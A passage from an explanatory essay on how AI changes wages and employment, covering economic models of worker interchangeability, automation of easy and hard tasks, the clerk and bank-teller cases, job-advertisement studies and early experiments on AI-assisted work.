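The weaker worker produces almost twice as much as before, and the stronger worker's advantage has nearly disappeared. The stronger worker's output stays at 2 only because the technology is exactly as good as that worker. If the technology had a quality of 1.5 and nine in ten tasks were standardized, the stronger worker's output would fall to 1.54 and the weaker worker's would rise to 1.44. Firms with poor technology therefore have little reason to standardize, and in the model the firms with the best technology standardize most.

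The gap between workers also shrank in Gans and Goldfarb's model, but in this case people are still needed for every task, so they have no freed hours to spend on the one they do best.

### How easy replacement lowers pay

A smaller gap between workers does not in itself reduce anyone's pay, and the weaker worker might even expect a raise. Pay falls because the firm's alternative to hiring any particular person improves:

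1. The firm has already paid to create the job, for example by opening a restaurant. The job still exists when the worker leaves, so an empty job is worth something to the firm.
2. When a candidate turns up, both sides find out how well the person suits the job. The firm hires anyone above a minimum aptitude and otherwise keeps looking.
3. If most tasks are standardized, a better candidate would add little, so the firm lowers its minimum and fills the job sooner.
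4. An empty job that the firm can fill quickly is worth more than one that stays empty for months, so losing or turning down any one worker costs the firm less.
5. The firm has less reason to attract applicants with high pay, so it offers less.

The wage rule in the model makes the last two steps precise. Let *A* be a worker's average output per year and *V* the yearly value to the firm of having the job empty and open to other candidates. Let *e* be the elasticity of labour supply, meaning the percentage by which hiring rises when the firm raises pay by 1 per cent. The average wage is then

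(*A* − *V*) / (1 + 1/*e*)

In a made-up example where output *A* is 100, the value of the empty job *V* is 10 and *e* is 4, the wage is 72. If standardization raises output to 110 and the value of the empty job to 30, the wage falls to 64, so the worker produces 10 per cent more but earns 11 per cent less. The example holds *e* fixed, although it also changes in the full model. Most research on employers' power over wages is about the worker's alternatives, such as how many other employers are nearby, while Fukui and colleagues also consider the employer's alternatives.

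The model is set up to match American firms of different sizes, and their wages, around 1980. Firms can then pay to standardize more, at a cost chosen so that companies with 10,000 or more employees increase their share of total employment by 4.3 percentage points, as they did between 1980 and 2023. These companies raise their standardized share from 0.5 to about 0.63, while smaller firms hardly change. Output per worker at the large firms rises by more than 25 per cent, while wages there fall by about 8 per cent. The cost of hiring someone falls by nearly 40 per cent.

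Wages fall in the model because average pay equals what a worker could expect without this job plus a share of output, and that share shrinks as *s* rises. With the calibrated numbers, the share is about 37 per cent at *s* = 0.5 and 28 per cent at *s* = 0.63. Output rises by 25 per cent, but the part of pay that comes from output still falls by 7 or 8 per cent.

The best evidence for the model is that it predicts a puzzling fall in the pay premium at large firms. In the 1980s the largest American firms paid almost 60 per cent more than the smallest, but by the 2010s they paid only about 20 per cent more. In the model, the premium falls from over 50 per cent to about 30 per cent. If large firms had grown only because their technology improved, the model would predict an even higher premium, because they would have had to pay more to attract the extra workers.

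Two results are less bleak. Workers find jobs more easily because firms are less picky, although the jobs pay less. If all firms were alike and standardized equally, labour's share of output would not change. For example, if McDonald's threatened to replace its workers, they could answer that Burger King would hire them immediately. The share falls when a few advanced firms standardize much more than the rest.

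### Does this apply to office work?

Seula Kim, an economist who discussed the paper at a conference in May 2026, raised several objections. The most important in Kim (2026), *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, is that the mechanism depends on jobs that persist while unfilled. In an appendix, Fukui and colleagues consider what happens if an unfilled job vanishes at once. The empty job is then worth nothing, so standardization doesn't strengthen the firm's bargaining position. It lowers output per worker, because firms accept weaker candidates, and raises labour's share of that output. Wages still fall in this version, but because workers produce less, so it no longer explains why pay would lag behind productivity.

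Kim also points out that the model leaves out quitting for a better offer, training, and efforts to persuade workers to stay. Standardized jobs may have higher turnover, which would offset some of the savings on recruitment, and replacing people may be expensive in practice. There is also no direct evidence that large firms standardized more over these decades, and better working conditions or closer monitoring could also have shrunk the large-firm premium. Kim suggests checking whether wage markdowns rose most in the industries that standardized most.

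Some indirect evidence on hiring costs comes from surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body. The median cost of a hire at firms with more than 5,000 employees was about a third of the cost at firms with fewer than 100. That fits the model, but the surveys covered only members who chose to answer, and large firms may also recruit more cheaply because they do it all the time. Fukui and colleagues separately estimate from government data that a hire costs $71 in hotels and restaurants and $732 in health care.

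They built the model to explain low-wage services, and they distinguish commoditization, in which a person still does each task, from automation. Applying the model to knowledge work is therefore an inference. It seems reasonable for, say, an insurance office where every claims handler edits letters drafted by the same software, since the letters then depend more on the software and less on the handler. It is less convincing where the software writes and sends the letters itself. Office jobs may also be less durable than restaurant jobs, because a restaurant without a cook has to hire one, while a firm that loses an analyst can often leave the post empty for a year. The freelance platform Upwork, where clients buy single pieces of work, allows a more direct test.

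### Easier tasks and more competitors

Making work easier also opens it to new people. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call it simplification when a technology reduces the skill a task requires, which helps less skilled workers more. In their model, AI can also automate a task or speed up everyone who does it. They used the same long-running survey of Americans as Freund and Mann to estimate how skills affect pay, and had language models rate how AI would change each task.

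In the middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent. The 90–10 ratio, the wage of someone near the top of the distribution divided by that of someone near the bottom, falls by 24 per cent. Automation and faster work produce most of the rise in average wages, and simplification produces most of the fall in inequality. Verbal skills lose the most value. Among college subjects, law, political science and philosophy lose value, while engineering gains. This is bad for many knowledge workers, although the average worker is better off.

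The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most. If AI makes a job easier, more people qualify for it and competition increases. Some of the fall only reflects a change in who does the job, since less skilled newcomers bring down the average wage. But an experienced worker who relied on being one of the few able to do the job still loses something, much as the interchangeability argument predicts.

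The rise in average wages depends heavily on who uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the costs that seem to keep less skilled workers from adopting it, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 per cent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent. Workers in their model learn on the job by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability, unlike those in Freund and Mann's model. They learn less from simplified tasks, so average skill declines over time.

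Simplification and commoditization are nearly the same technical change, but average wages rise by more than a quarter in one model, while the largest employers cut wages in the other. The main difference is competition. Althoff and Reichardt assume that firms bid wages up to what each worker adds. In Fukui and colleagues' model, finding a job or a worker takes time, which lets firms pay less than that. Whether a claims handler gains from easier work therefore depends largely on whether another insurer would make a better offer.

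Easier work can also reduce the reward for doing it well. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) studies jobs in which the employer cannot write the worker's effort into a contract. AI makes all work less tiring, especially work that is merely satisfactory, so workers are more tempted to coast and employers have to pay more to prevent it.

A made-up example shows how this can end a good job. Full effort costs a worker the equivalent of 20 and produces an excellent report 80 per cent of the time. Passable effort costs 9 and produces one 40 per cent of the time. The firm can see only the report, so it pays a bonus for excellent ones. To make full effort worthwhile, the bonus must be at least 11/0.4, or 27.5, which comes to 22 on average. Paying for passable work would cost the firm only 9, but if full effort adds 18 to the value of the reports, the extra 13 is worth paying. Now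 suppose AI cuts the two effort costs to 16 and 3. The gap between them widens from 11 to 13, so the bonus has to rise to 32.5, or 26 on average, which is 23 more than passable work costs. The firm settles for passable work, and pay drops from 22 to 3, even though full effort would still have added 18 in value for 13 in extra effort. In Fahn and colleagues' model, workers may adopt AI on their own initiative even when doing so leaves both them and the firm worse off.

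### Knowing as much as the machine

In all these cases employers replace people with other people. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study what happens when an employer can use an AI that has the knowledge of some of its staff. They measure each person's knowledge as the share of problems the person can solve alone, from 0 to 1. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who take on problems as they come, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems that workers can't solve. Each request for help takes up a fixed part of a solver's time. In a law firm, for example, associates handle the routine cases and partners the difficult ones.

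AI adds a large number of agents with identical knowledge. If these agents are autonomous, meaning that they can be workers as well as solvers, a person with exactly the same knowledge is a perfect substitute for one and earns what it costs to rent it. Such people always earn less than they did before AI. The most knowledgeable people earn more, and if anyone else does, it is the least knowledgeable.

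Their formulas give numbers for a simple case in which knowledge is spread evenly over the population, each request takes half of a solver's time, and the AI can solve 85 per cent of problems. The unit of pay is the value of one solved problem.

| Problems the person can solve alone | Pay before AI | Pay with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 85 per cent, the same as the AI | 1.00 | 0.85 |
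| All | 1.58 | 2.00 |

The most knowledgeable people gain because AI agents now do the routine work and pass only the hardest problems to them. The least knowledgeable people gain from cheap and competent help. People who know about as much as the AI used to be well paid for solving problems, but now compete with agents that firms can rent in any number.

With a weaker AI, which can solve only 42.5 per cent of problems, the person who matches it falls from about 0.58 to 0.43. The least knowledgeable lose too, because the best solvers switch to helping AI agents and beginners have to get help from less able people. IESE Business School's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024) uses the law firm to explain the same result. An AI as good as an average associate lowers associates' wages and pushes the best of them up into partners' work, while an AI as good as a partner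 pushes the weakest partners down into routine work.

The results also depend on whether the AI can work autonomously or only give advice. If it can only give advice, the least knowledgeable workers gain more, the most knowledgeable gain less, and total output is lower. Ide and Talamàs think this difference explains why experiments with AI assistants often find the largest gains among weaker workers, while job advertisements for junior office staff have declined.

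The remaining-work claim fits people at the top of the scale fairly well here, since they earn more by concentrating on what the AI cannot solve. It fits people at the bottom badly, because those who know much less than a good AI cannot do any of the remaining work, yet their pay still rises as firms have more problems than people and agents can handle. Ide and Talamàs find that if computing power outstrips the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. If the AI can solve everything, even the most knowledgeable people lose. A single scale of knowledge also leaves out people like Anna and Ben in the previous section, who had the same pay but different strengths.

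### The price of the computing that could replace a person

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic on economic questions, considers the extreme case in which AI can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. The wage for each human skill then ends up at or below the cost of the computation needed to do the same work. If the computation that replaces an actuary costs $40 an hour, an employer has no reason to keep paying an actuary $60.

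Restrepo separates work that is essential for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, from work that it could keep growing without, such as live performance. He calls the essential kind "bottleneck" work, using the term more broadly than for a single task in a report. In the long run, he argues, machines do some of every kind of essential work. People may still do all of some non-essential work, but only where they earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since firms would otherwise automate it. Beck's 10 per cent of skills was valuable because machines could not do it, a limit that Restrepo treats as temporary.

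Wages can drop suddenly on the way to this limit. If computing power is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, a person who can do one task that machines cannot may earn a large premium because the skill is scarce. When AI learns that last task, the person's pay drops at once to the computing cost. If computing power is scarce instead, firms first automate the tasks that need the least computation, and wages approach the limit without a sudden drop.

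Total wages nevertheless end up higher than before AI. Restrepo argues that if they did not, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument holds if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, and it applies to total wages, so the actuary can still lose. Labour's share of national income still goes to zero, because computing power grows without limit and human labour does not.

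The economists invited to reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), are less sure that workers would gain. In *Discussion*, they note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not help workers, and in the past wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert tasks. They also doubt that computation can replace everything, since people watch athletes partly because athletes are human.

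Their other objection is that many tasks a machine could do would be far more expensive to automate. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate for computer vision that people would remain cheaper in some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating halved every year. The cost of running language models has been falling faster than that, so the wait may be shorter for office work. Until then, the cost of automation limits pay, but the limit is too high to matter for many people. An actuary who costs 60 an hour would be paid no more if no machine could do the work than if one could do it for 600 an hour.

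### When colleagues can take over the rest

A job can end before either kind of interchangeability is complete. A firm usually creates a job because its staff have too much to do or lack some skill. If software takes over part of everyone's work, the rest of the staff may have time to do one colleague's remaining tasks, and the firm then no longer needs that job.

Five analysts who each work 40 hours a week do 200 hours of work. If software saves a fifth of that time and the amount of work stays the same, four people can do the remaining 160 hours. In general, a team of *n* people can manage without one of them once software saves 1/*n* of the hours, which is half for a pair but only a twentieth for a team of twenty. Software can therefore make one analyst unnecessary even if it can't do most of that analyst's work.

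Workers become interchangeable when their colleagues can do the tasks that automation leaves them. An analyst who spends the remaining hours negotiating with a regulator nobody else knows is safe, while one who writes the same kind of summary as everybody else is not. Even the analyst who writes the team's best summaries may be at risk if the other four write good enough ones and can also do something that analyst cannot. Simplifying tasks makes this more likely because it helps colleagues do work that used to be beyond them.

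Several things slow this process. Clients may want more analysis when it gets cheaper, managers may prefer to keep people they like, and a team with no spare capacity cannot cover for illness. At iKang, a Chinese check-up company, the work was unusually easy to share out because any qualified radiologist could read any chest scan.

### Workers who are hard to replace

If being easy to replace lowers a worker's pay, being hard to replace should raise it. Bloesch, Larsen and Taska (2022), in *Which Workers Earn More at Productive Firms?*, explain this with a restaurant that employs one cook and one waiter and can't sell anything without both. A new waiter can start almost at once, but a new cook, even an experienced one, first has to learn the recipes. When the restaurant becomes popular and raises its prices, the owner has more to lose if the cook leaves, and so pays the cook more to stay.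 The waiter still gets the going rate. Economists call the cook's advantage hold-up power.

Being a bottleneck is therefore not enough. The worker's position must differ from others in the firm, affect their output, and require skills that take time to learn on the job. The waiter's work affects the output of others, but its skills don't take long to learn. The same might be true of an office worker whose four remaining hours of work are indispensable to the report but could be handed over to a newcomer in an afternoon.

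To see who has this power, Bloesch and colleagues measured how Danish firms' profits changed when an employee died. Profits fell most after the death of a manager, even relative to the manager's pay. The losses were moderate for professionals, technicians and skilled manual workers, and smallest for administrative, low-wage service and less skilled manual staff. They also used American job advertisements to measure how much each job's tasks differ from those of other jobs in the same firm. Profits fell more after deaths in occupations whose tasks differed more.

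They then measured how much of a lasting rise in a firm's productivity reaches the wages of people who stay there. When productivity rose by 10 per cent, managers' wages rose by about 1.4 per cent, those of professionals, technicians and skilled manual workers by 0.6 to 0.7 per cent, and those of administrative, sales and low-wage service staff by 0.4 per cent. Occupations with more distinctive tasks got more, while a higher average level of education did not help. The two administrative assistants whom anyone in the office could cover for are in the group that gains least from a productive employer, which fits the interchangeability argument. But even managers, who are hard to replace, got only about a seventh of the percentage gain in productivity, so the client's 1,900 in the consultant example is closer to a limit than to what an employee could expect.

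This power also gives firms a reason to remove it. Bloesch and colleagues note that an employer could train workers to do each other's jobs, or change production so that one absence does less damage. The restaurant owner could teach the waiter to cook. An office could give software all the files and past decisions on an account, so that a new person could take over the account within days. A human would still do the task, but the person who used to do it would have lost much of the advantage the cook had. The Danish and American data come from before ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether firms have started using software this way.

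## What forty years of computerization did to partly automated jobs

Pay and employment data from the decades before ChatGPT show what happened to jobs that lost some of their tasks to office software but survived. Autor and Thompson studied these data for the United States from 1980 to 2018, using two occupations to explain their idea and 303 to test it.

Accounting clerks in 1980 recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements, looked for discrepancies and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Most of this followed fixed rules, and computers took over much of it in both occupations. Standard reasoning would expect the two groups to fare alike. If a skill earns the same wherever people use it, falling demand for rule-following should lower pay in both jobs, and an exposure score would put both at similar risk.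 In fact they went opposite ways (pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation):

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Over forty years of computerization, inventory clerks went from earning 9 per cent more than accounting clerks to earning 32 per cent less. The reversal happened because computers left accounting clerks with the problems and decisions that take training, while inventory clerks kept counting, stocking and weighing, which nearly anyone can do. Accounting clerks' remaining work became more valuable, but their number fell by half a million, while inventory clerks' remaining work became less valuable and their number grew by almost a million.

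Multiplying the number of jobs by hourly pay gives a rough estimate of each group's combined hourly earnings. Accounting clerks earned about $21 million an hour in 1980 and about $20 million in 2018, when fewer of them shared the total. Inventory clerks' combined hourly earnings rose from under $8 million to over $18 million, although each clerk earned less.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson's model has two main assumptions. The first is that expertise runs along a single scale, and a person can do every task at or below their own level but none above it. Experts can therefore compete with beginners for simple work, but not the reverse. The second is that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't do. Most professionals, for example, file their own travel expenses instead of leaving them to a specialist, because only the traveller knows what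 each expense was for.

Suppose a job has five tasks whose difficulty, on a scale of ten, is 2, 2, 3, 8 and 10, an average of 5. In the model, automating the three easy tasks raises the average to 9, which raises pay and reduces the number of qualified workers. Automating the two hard ones lowers the average to 2.3, and anyone at level 3 can then do the whole job, so more people apply and pay falls. Automation matters in this model because it changes who can get the job, whereas in O-ring models it matters because it frees a worker's hours for the other tasks.

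It is easier to see why more people qualify for a job when its hard tasks are automated than why fewer qualify when its easy tasks are. Anyone who held the job could presumably already do its hardest tasks, so on a literal reading the entry bar stays the same when the easy ones go. The average difficulty of the work rises, though, and so does the amount of expert work each person does. This might raise the bar because a clerk who could manage one awkward reconciliation a week may not be able to do them all day.

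Whether a task is easy or hard also depends on the job it belongs to. Working out prices may be the most demanding thing a stock clerk does but a chore for an accountant. Software that does it removes the need for that skill in both jobs, so the same program can lower clerks' pay and raise accountants' pay.

The model assumes that tasks come in bundles but doesn't explain why. Autor and Thompson think it is self-evident that they do, probably because splitting them up would take too much communication. The model doesn't cover jobs that an employer can easily break apart, which Garicano and colleagues call weak bundles.

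### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the model, Autor and Thompson scored how much expertise each task takes using the words in its description, so that the score would not depend on anybody's opinion of the task. They relied on a theory of language called the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds roughly that people use common words for common things and rare, specialised words for specialised ones. A word counts towards expertise if it is rare and its subject is easy to guess. "Grout" counts because it is uncommon and almost always about tiling, while "whim" is uncommon but could appear anywhere. The word frequencies come from a guide that educators use.

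Occupations whose tasks score higher on this measure pay more, which is some reason to trust it. But it probably works less well for skills that people describe in plain words. "Persuade a reluctant client" contains no jargon, yet it may be harder than a task full of technical terms. This matters for the remaining-work claim because its supporters often expect judgement and dealing with people to be what is left.

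Autor and Thompson next identified which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They compared the US government's descriptions of occupational tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O*NET from 2018. The two sources almost never use the same wording, even for the same task, so Autor and Thompson turned every description into an embedding, a set of coordinates that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured the distance between every 1977 task and every 2018 task, and used a cut-off distance to sort the tasks into those that had disappeared, those that had stayed and those that were new.

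A task can disappear from a description for reasons other than automation. The employer may have given it to another department or sent it abroad, or the people who wrote the later description may have thought it too minor to list. A separate test that uses only the tasks of 1977 avoids much of this problem.

### What happened in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson combined these scores with pay and employment in 303 occupations that cover civilian work in the United States. Relative to other occupations, pay rose in those that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, and fell in those that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction to pay.

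The number of tasks had a separate effect, and it was only weakly related to changes in expertise:

| Change in the occupation | Relative pay | Relative employment |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining tasks need more expertise | rises | falls |
| Remaining tasks need less expertise | falls | rises |
| More tasks | rises | rises |
| Fewer tasks | no decline | falls |

Autor and Thompson treat the first two rows as changes in supply, since more or fewer people are able to do the occupation's work, and the last two as changes in demand, since employers want more or less of that work. On this evidence, losing tasks did not in itself make the people who stayed worth less. But jobs that lost their easy tasks did lose workers, both because there was less to do and because the remaining work was harder. When a job lost its hard tasks, having less to do reduced employment, while the easier work raised it by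 letting more people do the job. Among inventory clerks, the second effect was evidently much stronger.

The test that relies on 1977 alone calculates how an occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Nobody writing the 1977 descriptions could have known which jobs would later pay well, yet this calculation predicted which occupations would lose expertise and pay by 2018 and which would gain both. Pay rose with a gain in expertise by about as much as it fell with an equal loss. Employment also followed the model's pattern. In this test, having many routine tasks to lose did reduce pay somewhat, separately from any effect on expertise, so the "no decline" in the table is incomplete.

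Occupations full of routine work have shrunk in rich countries since the 1980s. Economists expected their wages to fall as demand did, but wages often held up or rose. The difference between accounting clerks and inventory clerks helps explain this, because an average over all routine occupations combines the two.

Proofreaders' main job used to be comparing a manuscript with the printer's proof to catch typesetting errors. Digital proofs made that unnecessary, and proofreaders now work more like copy editors, improving grammar and structure with the author, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the research. There are fewer of them, and they earn more. But chatbots now improve grammar and structure well too, so the work left to proofreaders is also exposed to automation.

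### Whose pay rose, and why there are fewer clerks

All these results are relative to the average occupation. Total American employment grew by more than half between 1980 and 2018, so an occupation that kept the same number of workers became a smaller share of all jobs. The number of accounting clerks fell by 31 per cent, as the table shows, but their share of all jobs fell by more than half.

As with the travel agents, accounting clerks' average pay may also have risen because the lowest-paid people left. Take three clerks who earn $8, $13 and $18 an hour. If the first leaves and the others' pay stays the same, the average goes from $13 to $15.50, a 19 per cent rise. That is half the rise among accounting clerks, so the departure of the lowest-paid third could account for a good part of it, though probably not all. Likewise, some of the fall among inventory clerks may reflect lower-paid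 people joining rather than pay cuts for those already there.

Hardly any of the clerks in the 2018 figures were in the 1980 ones, since somebody who was 30 in 1980 was 68 by 2018. The data show what a position pays, but not what happened to the half-million people whose positions disappeared. An older example has the same gap. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) mentions the artisan weavers of the Industrial Revolution, whose replacements at the power looms earned half as much. That wage doesn't show what the weavers themselves lived on afterwards.

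The most serious question is why there are fewer accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson argue that the work got harder and fewer people could do it. A more ordinary explanation is that software let each clerk keep more books, and businesses didn't want that much more bookkeeping. They rule this out in their model by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above 1, so customers spend more in total when the price falls. In a footnote, they accept that saturated demand is a plausible alternative.

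Rising pay is the main evidence against the alternative explanation, a fall in demand, because that would normally push wages down. But average pay could still have risen if demand fell and the weakest clerks left first. It is also unclear whether people able to do an accounting clerk's harder tasks became scarce, as the supply explanation requires, because the share of American adults with a university degree roughly doubled over the same period.

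A clerk deciding whether to retrain would want to know which explanation is right. If qualified people are scarce, learning the harder tasks should lead to one of the better-paid jobs. If businesses need fewer clerks, a newly qualified clerk may find no vacancy, and the higher pay goes to those who already have the work. The figures for 1980 and 2018 cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

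The number of jobs also fell slowly, from 1.62 to 1.11 million in 38 years. Retirement alone could cover that decline of about 1 per cent a year, without anyone losing a job. If AI caused the same decline in five years, about 7 per cent of the jobs would go each year, too many for retirement alone to cover.

### Bank tellers

The usual example of a job that grew despite automation is the American bank teller. According to the University of Michigan, the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, while cash machines became widespread. The standard explanation, as Fortune (2026) retells it, is that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. If a machine cuts the number of tellers in each branch by a third, a bank needs 50% more branches to employ the same number, and for a long time banks seem to have expanded at least that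 much. The tellers' work changed too. Steele and Cruz point out that selling investment products on commission is a very different job from cashing cheques.

The number of bank tellers rose after machines took over counting out cash, unlike the number of accounting clerks. Counting out cash was presumably the easy part of the job, so if tellers had followed the clerks' pattern, automating it would have left fewer of them, each earning more. Their numbers rose because automation made the service cheaper and demand for it grew, which is the effect behind the Jevons paradox.

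The number of tellers dropped after 2010, by two-thirds according to Steele and Cruz, who cite Oks's *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). That figure looks too high, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 350,000 tellers in the early 2020s, about 40 per cent below the peak. Customers who could deposit a cheque or pay a friend by phone had little reason to visit a branch. Oks concludes that "it is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers".

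Bank customers came in to deal with cash, and while they were there tellers could sell them a savings account or a loan. When phone apps let customers stay away, the selling stopped too, however good the tellers were at it. The apps did not have to become good at the tellers' remaining work to have this effect. A worker's valuable 10 per cent may likewise depend on the routine 90 per cent, if the routine part brings in the client. A consultant who no longer collects a client's data, for instance, may no longer hear about the client's next problem.

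Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". That may be so, but the ATM phase ended without warning. In 2005, three decades of evidence suggested that teller jobs would keep growing. Fortune also says that Excel enlarged accounting departments instead of gutting them. The departments may well have grown, but the country's accounting offices had a third fewer clerks by 2018, so Excel's effect on employment depends on which jobs one counts.

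### Job advertisements in 39 countries

Between 1980 and 2018, computers mostly took over tasks whose rules someone could write down. Language models can also do tasks that used to require years of training, so expert tasks may make up more of what they automate. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI both to make some people's expertise less valuable and to open fields such as law, health care and software to people who could not have entered them before.

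Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, and Daniel Carey looked for early signs of this in *AI, Automation, and Expertise* (2026). They compared hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). Advertisements fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, such as basic administration and data entry.

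Pay depended on which tasks AI could do. Advertised wages rose where it could do the simpler ones. Klein Teeselink and Carey give the example of a human resources specialist who hands over the paperwork and concentrates on difficult employee relations. Wages fell where AI could do the specialised tasks, as for junior software engineers. Klein Teeselink explained to Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the comparison is between jobs with the same number of tasks exposed to AI, where the exposed tasks are the easy ones in some jobs and the hard ones in others. He called the result early evidence. Steele and Cruz describe the gain for the first group as slight, over about two and a half years.

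The fall in advertisements may reflect employers' caution rather than jobs already lost to AI. It was larger in countries with strict employment protection, which King's College London explains by firms' reluctance to hire workers they cannot easily dismiss when they don't know whether they will need them in three years. The fall was smaller in countries with better digital infrastructure, which one would not expect if the firms best able to use AI were replacing people with it.

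Job advertisements are also a limited source of wage data. They show what employers offer new recruits, not what existing staff earn, and many don't state any pay. If firms stop advertising their most junior posts, the average advertised wage in an occupation rises even though no offer has improved, as with the three clerks.

Exposure scores add some uncertainty. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) examines the most widely used set, in which Eloundou and colleagues rated American jobs against a 2023 model. Applying these scores to other countries means assuming that jobs with the same title involve the same tasks there. Another group of researchers had three newer AI models apply the same scoring rules, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between them, so an occupation could count as highly exposed or hardly exposed depending on the model. If exposed jobs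 were already getting worse before ChatGPT, as the January 2026 paper *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* argues, then anyone comparing the years before and after its release will attribute to AI some of a decline that had other causes.

The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, adapts Klein Teeselink and Carey's measure and applies it to more than a billion job advertisements. In 22 per cent of advertised jobs, AI does the basic work and leaves people the more expert tasks. For example, a recruiter no longer screens CVs but still negotiates contracts. In another 52 per cent, AI takes the complex work, as it does for medical secretaries and IT systems administrators. Since 2021, wage growth has been 42 per cent higher in the first group than in the second, as the expertise model would predict.

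The employment figures, however, conflict with Autor and Thompson's finding that occupations needing more expertise shrank relative to others. Jobs in the first group, which AI has made more expert, have been growing twice as fast as those in the second. Both findings could be right. Advertisements measure hiring, and demand for expert work may have grown faster than the supply of qualified people, at least for a few years. PwC also sells advice on adopting AI, and its comparison does not show that AI caused either trend. Hiring of managers and professionals also rises and falls for other reasons, and 2021 is an unusual starting year because firms were recruiting heavily after the pandemic.

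## Experiments on what people add to a machine's work

Nobody can tell from a job advertisement how much better a recruiter does the work than the recruiter's software would do it unattended. An experiment can measure this. Let a person's added contribution be the result that the person and the machine get together, minus the result that the machine gets alone. Take a machine that writes reports scoring 80 out of 100 by itself, and two people who might use it:

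| | Score unaided | Score with the machine | Gain from having the machine | Added to the machine's 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 82 | 32 | 2 |
| Expert | 75 | 90 | 15 | 10 |

The machine narrows the gap between the novice and the expert from 25 points to 8, and the novice gains twice as much from it as the expert. But a firm that already has the machine gains only 2 more points by employing the novice, compared with 10 by employing the expert.

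Most experiments miss this, because they compare people who have the tool with people who don't and never run the tool on its own. Such a design does give part of the answer. The difference between the two contributions always equals the gap between the two assisted scores (here 8), since the machine's own score cancels out. The size of each contribution, however, depends on a number that nobody measured. Assisted scores of 82 and 90 fit all of these cases:

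| Machine's score alone | Novice adds | Expert adds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 50 |
| 80 | 2 | 10 |
| 85 | −3 | 5 |

If the machine scores 40, the firm needs both people and they are almost equally useful, but if it scores 85, the firm gets a better report without the novice.

Points don't measure how much money the work is worth. The last ten might decide whether a contract holds up in court, or they might be polish that no client notices. A machine working "alone" is also an idealisation, since somebody has to type the request. In practice, "alone" means roughly what a person with no relevant skill would get by asking, so skill at asking counts as part of a person's contribution.

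### The first experiments

In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published one of the first controlled experiments with ChatGPT. They paid 453 university-educated professionals to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails like those they wrote at work. Everyone did the first task unaided, and half had ChatGPT for the second. The ChatGPT group took 40 per cent less time, and graders from the same professions scored its work 18 per cent higher. Grades also converged in the ChatGPT group, where a person's first grade predicted their second only about half as well as it did in the other group.

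About two-thirds of the ChatGPT users said they had handed in its first answer without editing it. However skilled they were without it, these users added almost nothing, since the client could have pasted in the same request. In *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) call the habit "passive pasting" and read it as a sign of automation rather than learning. Some of the convergence in grades is to be expected when many people submit work from the same model.

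Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a large software company, which gave them an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour than those who did not yet have it. Brookings puts the improvement at 34 per cent for novices and low-skilled agents, with minimal effects for the most experienced. The usual explanation, which *Who the Agent Rewards* repeats, is that the model had learned the best agents' methods and its suggestions spread them to everyone else.

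This is close to the interchangeability argument, because a customer could now get much of a veteran's skill from a beginner. But the assistant never answered customers alone, and an agent decided what to send in every chat. The small gain among veterans could therefore mean either that they added a great deal the assistant lacked, or that they added so little that anyone could have replaced them.

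Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known of these early experiments, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of them used GPT-4 for 18 tasks connected with launching a new shoe. Compared with consultants who worked without it, they finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43 per cent, and those above average by 17 per cent.

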